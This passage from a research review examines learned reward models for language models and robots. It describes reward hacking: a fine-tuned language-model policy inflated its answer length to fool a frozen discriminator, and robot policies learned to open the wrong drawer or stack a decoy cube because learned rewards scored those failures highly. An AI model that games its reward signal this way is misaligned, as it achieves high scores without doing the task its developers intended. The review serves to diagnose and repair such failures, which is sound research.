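| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

When the demonstrations were cut from 4,000 to 500, fine-tuning lost 21 points and PARED alone lost fewer than 8. PARED beat fine-tuning with 500 demonstrations but did worse than it with 4,000. That fits the argument for few features, but these results are for policies, and Wiliński and colleagues don't report the reward's accuracy at both sizes or try a more flexible reward on the 500. *Inverse-RLignment* and R-AIRL both used thousands of demonstrations and didn't vary the number.

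PARED's resilience may come more from Gemma's scores than from the small number of features. As a control, Wiliński and colleagues trained the original model to maximise the plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness, with no discriminator. It won 72.4% of comparisons, close to PARED's 72.1% with 4,000 demonstrations. The learned weights made a difference when training started from the fine-tuned model, where PARED won 85.8% and the plain average 73.8%. When they repeated this with a Gemma model as the policy, the plain average did better than PARED both without fine-tuning (68.4% against 51.7%) and after it (75.9% against 61.8%).

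### Recognising the writer

The expert in these experiments was often a stronger language model, so the style shortcut usually distinguishes one model's writing from another's. GSM8K is an exception because its solutions were written by humans. PARED reduces the shortcut by hiding the wording from the reward model, but the eight numbers it uses instead can still reveal who or what wrote the answer.

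Wiliński and colleagues found that their discriminators separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers with an area under the curve of about 0.87. When they instead compared GPT-5.1's demonstrations with its own answers to the same questions under a neutral prompt, the area fell to 0.68, so much of the original separation came from which model had written the answer. The reward was also only moderately useful for choosing among 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. The answer chosen using the reward beat a random one in 58% of comparisons, which Wiliński and colleagues attribute partly to how alike the 16 answers were.

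Length was the clearest shortcut. When the discriminator was fitted once and then frozen, the fine-tuned policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end of training, the discriminator nearly always scored the policy's answers above the expert's. Because the discriminator's weights are readable, Wiliński and colleagues could trace this to large positive weights on length. Refitting the discriminator during training held the average to 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%.

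Deleting length from the inputs worked about as well. With the other seven inputs, the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting. PARED without prior fine-tuning also did better with seven inputs than with eight (84.6% against 72.1%), though the two figures come from separate rounds of judging. Unlike refitting, deleting an input requires someone to know that it is misleading.

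*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, in which a critic reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and, in one setting, 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie when its probability of choosing correctly is below 0.55. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess once the policy matched the expert, and the policy would be learning from noise.

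On a set of mathematics problems, a small model reached 41.3% accuracy with RARO, 38.6% without ties and 36.9% when the critic was given one answer at a time. Fine-tuning gave 35.7%. RARO still rewards the critic for identifying the expert's answer by any means, including style. But there is some evidence that the critic learned more than style. When it judged a knockout tournament between 16 of the policy's own answers, accuracy rose to 53.6%. The expert had written none of these answers, so recognising the expert could not have helped.

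Reward models that learn from human preferences take similar shortcuts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of answers in which one is already preferred, not from demonstrations. Its method, Crome, has a language model list what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite an answer to be better or worse in one of these ways. The rewrites form new pairs with a known order. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, so that the reward model doesn't learn to reward length or formatting when neither answer is relevant. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%, and Crome beat the comparison models on 21 of the 23 reWordBench alterations tested. Making a good answer worse needs no preference data, so this half of the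 method could also work on expert demonstrations.

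## How these reward models fare on natural failures and under optimisation

Developers trained most of the robot reward models described so far partly on constructed failures, and often tested them on the same kind of failure. In use, a model has to score failures that nobody designed. A policy trained on its scores will also drift towards any behaviour that the model scores too highly, however rare that behaviour was in the test data. Three studies from 2026 tested reward models under these harder conditions.

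### Agreement with people's rankings

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three reward models with human judgements of real robots. It uses 723 tasks from RoboArena, the project that supplied RoboReward's natural failures. Each task had two to six attempts from similar starting conditions, and each attempt had a human score.

Tian and colleagues trained ReWiND themselves, on expert demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment. GVL needs no training. It prompts a VLM (here GPT-5) to score each frame of a video, with the frames shuffled so that the VLM can't simply score later ones higher. Robo-Dopamine is a VLM fine-tuned to predict progress, and it also receives a picture of the finished task.

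For each attempt, the researchers added up a model's scores over time, then checked how often these totals put two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The models' accuracy was 0.72 to 0.77 on pick-and-place tasks, in the low or mid 0.6s for pouring and for turning objects over, and 0.52 to 0.62 for tool use.

The models often missed mistakes in attempts that otherwise went to plan. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some missed the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Playing a video of a successful pour backwards does not produce an example of this kind of spill.

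Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to a shortage of failures in the training data. Their comparison supports this only weakly. GVL had no reward training on constructed failures, and it also became less accurate on harder tasks. ReWiND had no demonstrations from the test setting, and its ranking of attempts in Meta-World had depended on such demonstrations.

Adding up scores can also penalise fast attempts. Suppose a model scores ten frames a second. An arm that opens a drawer in four seconds, with scores rising steadily to 1, collects about 20 points. An arm that takes ten seconds to get halfway, with scores rising steadily to 0.5, collects about 25. The paper doesn't mention a correction for length.

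### Real failures as examples in a prompt

To find out whether real failures help, Tian and colleagues put examples of them in GVL's prompt. They tried three versions, each adding to the one before:

1. A written list of common mistakes on the task, which a language model had summarised from the RoboArena evaluators' comments.
2. Video frames of a real robot making those mistakes.
3. A score for every frame of a failed attempt. RoboArena has no such scores, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept scores that agreed with the evaluator's preference. The scores for the worse attempt became the example.

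The written list made little difference. Adding video frames raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place and pushing, where failures are easy to see. Accuracy on tool use and pouring rose by about 10%, but only with the frame-by-frame scores. In one video, GVL's score fell sharply after the robot dropped a wiper only when the prompt included those frame-by-frame scores.

A few real failures can therefore make a VLM's scores more accurate without any training. The experiment doesn't show that real failures work better than constructed ones, because it didn't include prompts with rewound or mismatched clips for comparison. The comments also came from evaluations of the same tasks, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept the example attempts out of the test.

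Tian and colleagues argue for collecting more failures, which costs much more for robots than for language models. Many robot failures already happen during routine testing, but most public datasets omit them because the datasets are meant for training policies that imitate experts. Tian and colleagues ask companies and laboratories to label and release these failed attempts, especially dangerous ones and those that look like progress. They also want better simulators and video models that can generate failures to supplement real data.

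Tian and colleagues answer several objections. VLMs have already seen accidents on the web, but that material doesn't show how heavily people would penalise a particular robot's behaviour. Cameras can't record force or touch, but people judged the same attempts well without that information. Some researchers would rather have the model estimate its own uncertainty, but Tian and colleagues reply that it is very hard to calibrate a model's rate of false successes using only successes. This argument is weaker against using constructed failures, which do allow such calibration, but only for failures that resemble them.

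### Constructed and natural failures in Robometer's training data

Robometer's training set, which Liang and colleagues assembled from about 20 sources, contains both kinds of failure. The table groups the sources and totals their published counts.

| Source | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| Expert robot demonstrations | 801,067 |
| Human videos and paired human-robot recordings | 72,932 |
| RoboReward's training set, including its constructed failures | 45,072 |
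| Simulated attempts from collections that include failures | 102,202 |
| Real-robot attempts from collections that include failures | 38,097 |

Real-robot collections with failures make up less than 4% of the data. Many of the simulated failures are constructed. For one simulated collection, for instance, Liang and colleagues replayed demonstrations with random noise added to every action.

Robometer also adds rewound clips and mismatched pairs during training, as ReWiND does. Most failed attempts have no progress labels, so Robometer learns from them by ranking a successful clip above a failed one for the same instruction. Both clips always have eight frames, so the model can't use length to tell which is better.

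To measure what these comparisons add, Liang and colleagues trained one version on progress labels alone and another with comparisons but no failed attempts. They tested both versions and the full model on real attempts from new scenes.

| Training | Ranking of attempts (Kendall) | Score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
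| With failed attempts as well | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons built without failed attempts produced more than two thirds of the improvement in ranking, and failed attempts added the remaining 0.10. That figure doesn't measure what natural failures contribute, because the failed attempts include simulated ones and the split depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the two kinds of data. All three versions scored 0.93 to 0.95 for correlation with time on successful videos, so that test alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

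### Four ways to look successful

The survey of robotic reward models by Guoqiang Liang and colleagues includes RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark built from natural failures. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 1,117 videos of trained policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of real robot. Annotators marked when each part of a task was complete and when the robot undid it, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that can fall as well as rise.

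In most videos, real success and the usual signs of success appear together. The researchers therefore grouped some videos into four contrast suites, in which one appears without the other.

| Suite | Example | What a good reward model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot wipes the table, but the stain remains | Score it below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot places an object neatly in the wrong spot | Score it below an attempt that follows the instruction |
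| Persistence/Reversal | The robot shelves some books, then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Visibility | The camera doesn't show where the object landed | Report that it can't tell |

The slipped grip in the drawer example belongs to the first suite.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 models: 19 specialised reward models, seven proprietary VLMs, and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. They examined the final scores and whether each score moved in the right direction from one second to the next. The reference score changed at 17,381 of these steps and fell at 1,702 of them. Nearly all the decreases came at the end of a failed attempt or after the robot dropped or failed to release something.

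### Why RoboReward selects well and detects few losses

RoboReward's final scores picked out successes well. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts it scored highest, 93% of them were fully complete, compared with 47% for a random selection. Yet it detected only 4.4% of drops in task progress, the lowest share of any model.

Selection requires only that the final scores be in the right order, and RoboReward was trained to grade finished attempts. To get a score for each second, the researchers gave it progressively longer clips from the start of the video. The score stayed the same at 73% of the steps where the reference changed, because five grades are too coarse to reflect most changes. For instance, if a robot drops a cup on the way to the shelf, the attempt may deserve a 2 both before and after the drop.

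RoboReward's constructed failures may add to the problem because they never show progress being lost. A demonstration cut short stops early but never goes backwards, and a new instruction changes the grade of the whole video. Robometer, which was trained on rewound clips, detected 26.3% of the falls. Among the falls in which the robot undid a completed part of the task, Robometer detected 55% and RoboReward detected none, but these falls came from only seven attempts.

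The benchmark can't show how much rewinding contributed, because Robometer and RoboReward also differ in training data, training objective and form of output. Other models on the list differ in size and camera inputs. The benchmark did not test ReWiND itself.

### General-purpose models

The proprietary VLMs had no special training as reward models, but the best of them ranked finished attempts better than any specialised model. The table shows a selection. The VLMs saw the whole video and scored every frame.

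| Model | Ranking of final scores (Kendall) | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.695 | 24.4% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.646 | 23.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.601 | 19.6% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.332 | 7.5% | 32.2% |
| Flora-Rewarder (specialised) | 0.572 | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Robometer (specialised) | 0.473 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| RoboReward 4B (specialised) | 0.314 | 4.4% | 20.9% |
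| VLAC-Cut (specialised) | 0.261 | 26.8% | 27.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. When the leading VLMs predicted a fall, they were usually right, but they missed about three quarters or more of the falls. The specialised models raised many more false alarms. Only about 10% of the changes were falls, so random predictions of a fall would be right about 10% of the time.

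A reward model's accuracy also depends partly on the prompt. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw only two frames, one second apart, and had to say which was closer to success, it detected 35.5% of the falls, and only 32.6% of the falls it predicted were real.

Wrong placements were especially hard to detect. Of the 54 falls that followed a placement at the wrong destination, VLMs that saw the whole video detected at most 6%. Robometer did better, but no specialised model detected more than half. Unlike a dropped object, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction.

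Switching to a less informative camera view of the same attempt lowered the accuracy of 24 of the 26 models in this comparison. None of the models had an output for insufficient evidence, so they had to give a score even when the camera missed the decisive moment.

### Low error and high regret

Chen and colleagues' results on HalfCheetah showed that a reward model can do well on a fixed set of attempts and still train a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *CRITICHACK*, writing that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained policy.

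For example, suppose half of all attempts open the drawer and have a true reward of 1, while the rest have a true reward of 0. A learned reward gives 0.99 to the successes and 0 to almost all the failures, but it gives 1 to the one attempt in a thousand that fails by banging the cabinet in an odd way. Its average error is only about 0.006. However, a policy that maximises this learned reward will always bang the cabinet instead of opening the drawer, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

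Such exceptions are compatible with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between reward accuracy and policy performance.

### Training policies against a frozen reward

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Using the simulator's records, they counted an attempt as a success if it opened the middle drawer at least 54 mm, and as a wrong-object failure if it missed that target but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm beyond its starting position.

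The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further with several rewards that stayed fixed during training, and tested the resulting policies on 512 starting conditions.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
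| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer as the reward increased both success and wrong-object failures. Training with true completion as the reward increased success at least as much, with almost no increase in wrong-object failures, so the increase in failures isn't inherent to the task. RoboReward-8B gave similar results to Robometer. These results come from five training runs each for Robometer and true completion, and three for RoboReward-8B.

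The policies behaved the same way on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with true completion. Success rose in both cases, so the Robometer policy would have looked like an improvement on success rate alone.

In Liang and colleagues' own real-robot experiments, RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. This ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. The policy trained with RoboReward reached 55% success, compared with 85% for one trained with Robometer. Luo and colleagues found the same kind of error in Robometer.

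### When a mistake becomes more common

The increase follows from the scores of the policy's other failures. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of each trajectory by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If every attempt with outcome $c$ has the same score $r_c$, and $p_c$ is that outcome's initial share, its new share is

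$$p_c(s)=\frac{p_c\,e^{s r_c}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{s r_k}},\qquad s=\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

A larger $s$ means stronger optimisation. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log p_c(s)=r_c-\sum_k p_k(s)\,r_k.$$

The sum is the average score at that strength of optimisation. An outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when it scores above the average.

Suppose a policy opens the right drawer in 20% of attempts, opens the wrong one in 10%, and makes little progress in the other 70%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, so it ranks the right drawer highest.

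| Strength $s$ | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Little progress | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 40.6% | 16.6% | 42.8% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 67.7% | 20.5% | 11.8% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.69 |

At first, opening the wrong drawer scores far above the average score, so it doubles in frequency while success more than triples. Opening the wrong drawer becomes rarer only after the average score passes 0.6. In the experiment, Robometer gave the initial policy's attempts an average score of 0.32 overall, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, so both outcomes were due to become more common.

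If the wrong drawer scores 0.7 and the right one 0.6, the success rate rises from 20% to 47% at $s=5$ as optimisation gets stronger, then falls to 21% at $s=20$ and 1% at $s=50$. Luo and colleagues also observed this classic pattern of over-optimisation. In a more restricted experiment, a policy learned to choose among 24 fixed settings of a frozen network. During one run, the average score from Robometer rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

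A failure's score has to be compared with the scores of the outcomes it can replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the target less often. The decoy's score therefore has to be compared with the target's rather than with the average over all attempts.

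Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, stacking it scored 0.67 on average, while stacking the target scored 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong-object stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69%. For two other arrangements they predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero. The rule correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of their main studies, and in seven of these they made the prediction before training.

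The formula assumes that training only changes how often a policy produces its existing behaviours. Real training can also produce new ones, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### What an overall score of 0.850 hid

Before training, Robometer appeared accurate overall on the initial policy's 512 attempts, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.850. When the only failures included were wrong-object ones, the area was 0.539, little better than guessing.

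The overall figure is a weighted average. There were 424 failures, of which 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, mostly attempts with little progress. Robometer separated successes from these others with an area of 0.914, so

$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.850.$$

Even a model that always rejected the other failures but guessed on the wrong-object ones would score about 0.915. The overall area under the curve mostly measures performance on easy failures, which training soon makes rare.

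Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction while keeping the videos the same. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all the scores dropped almost to zero. When it named the top drawer, videos in which the middle drawer opened still averaged 0.747, while videos in which the top drawer opened averaged 0.602. Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant, and RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

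Constructed negatives might fill this gap. Robometer had been trained on two relevant kinds, but its mismatched pairs, like ReWiND's, probably do little to teach a model to tell one drawer from another. RoboReward's rewritten instructions are closer to what is needed, but its final check may have removed many wrong-object examples. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on a different object in the same scene, such as an upper-drawer video paired with the middle-drawer instruction. They didn't train a reward model on such examples.

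### Checking and repairing the reward

The growth rule provides a test that needs no policy training. The test is to run the initial policy, label the outcomes, score the attempts, and check whether wrong-object failures score above the outcomes they could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts in the CriticHack studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The test covers only labelled outcomes, so someone has to think of the mistake in advance.

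For wrong-object failures, Luo and colleagues also found a repair that leaves the reward model unchanged:

1. After an attempt, copy the simulator's record of the scene at each of the eight moments that Robometer sees.
2. Put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and leave the robot and the named object as they are.
3. Render the eight images again and have Robometer score them.

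If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61.

Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. On the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% with the original Robometer reward.

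Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not fix the problem. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre reduced the policy's successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. Almost all the initial successes had nudged another drawer, so the rule removed their reward too.

The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't score attempts on a real robot. It helps only when the mistake involves an unnamed object. If a robot puts the right cup on the wrong shelf, the repair leaves the cup there, so the images don't change.

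A simple success classifier trained on a small amount of labelled experience also worked. Luo and colleagues trained it on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, in an experiment with a different initial policy and cabinet layout. Most of the attempts came from the policies themselves, including some policies that had trained on a learned reward. The classifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Training on its score raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, whereas training on Robometer's score raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The classifier works for only one task, but its training data included the kinds of mistakes it later had to score.
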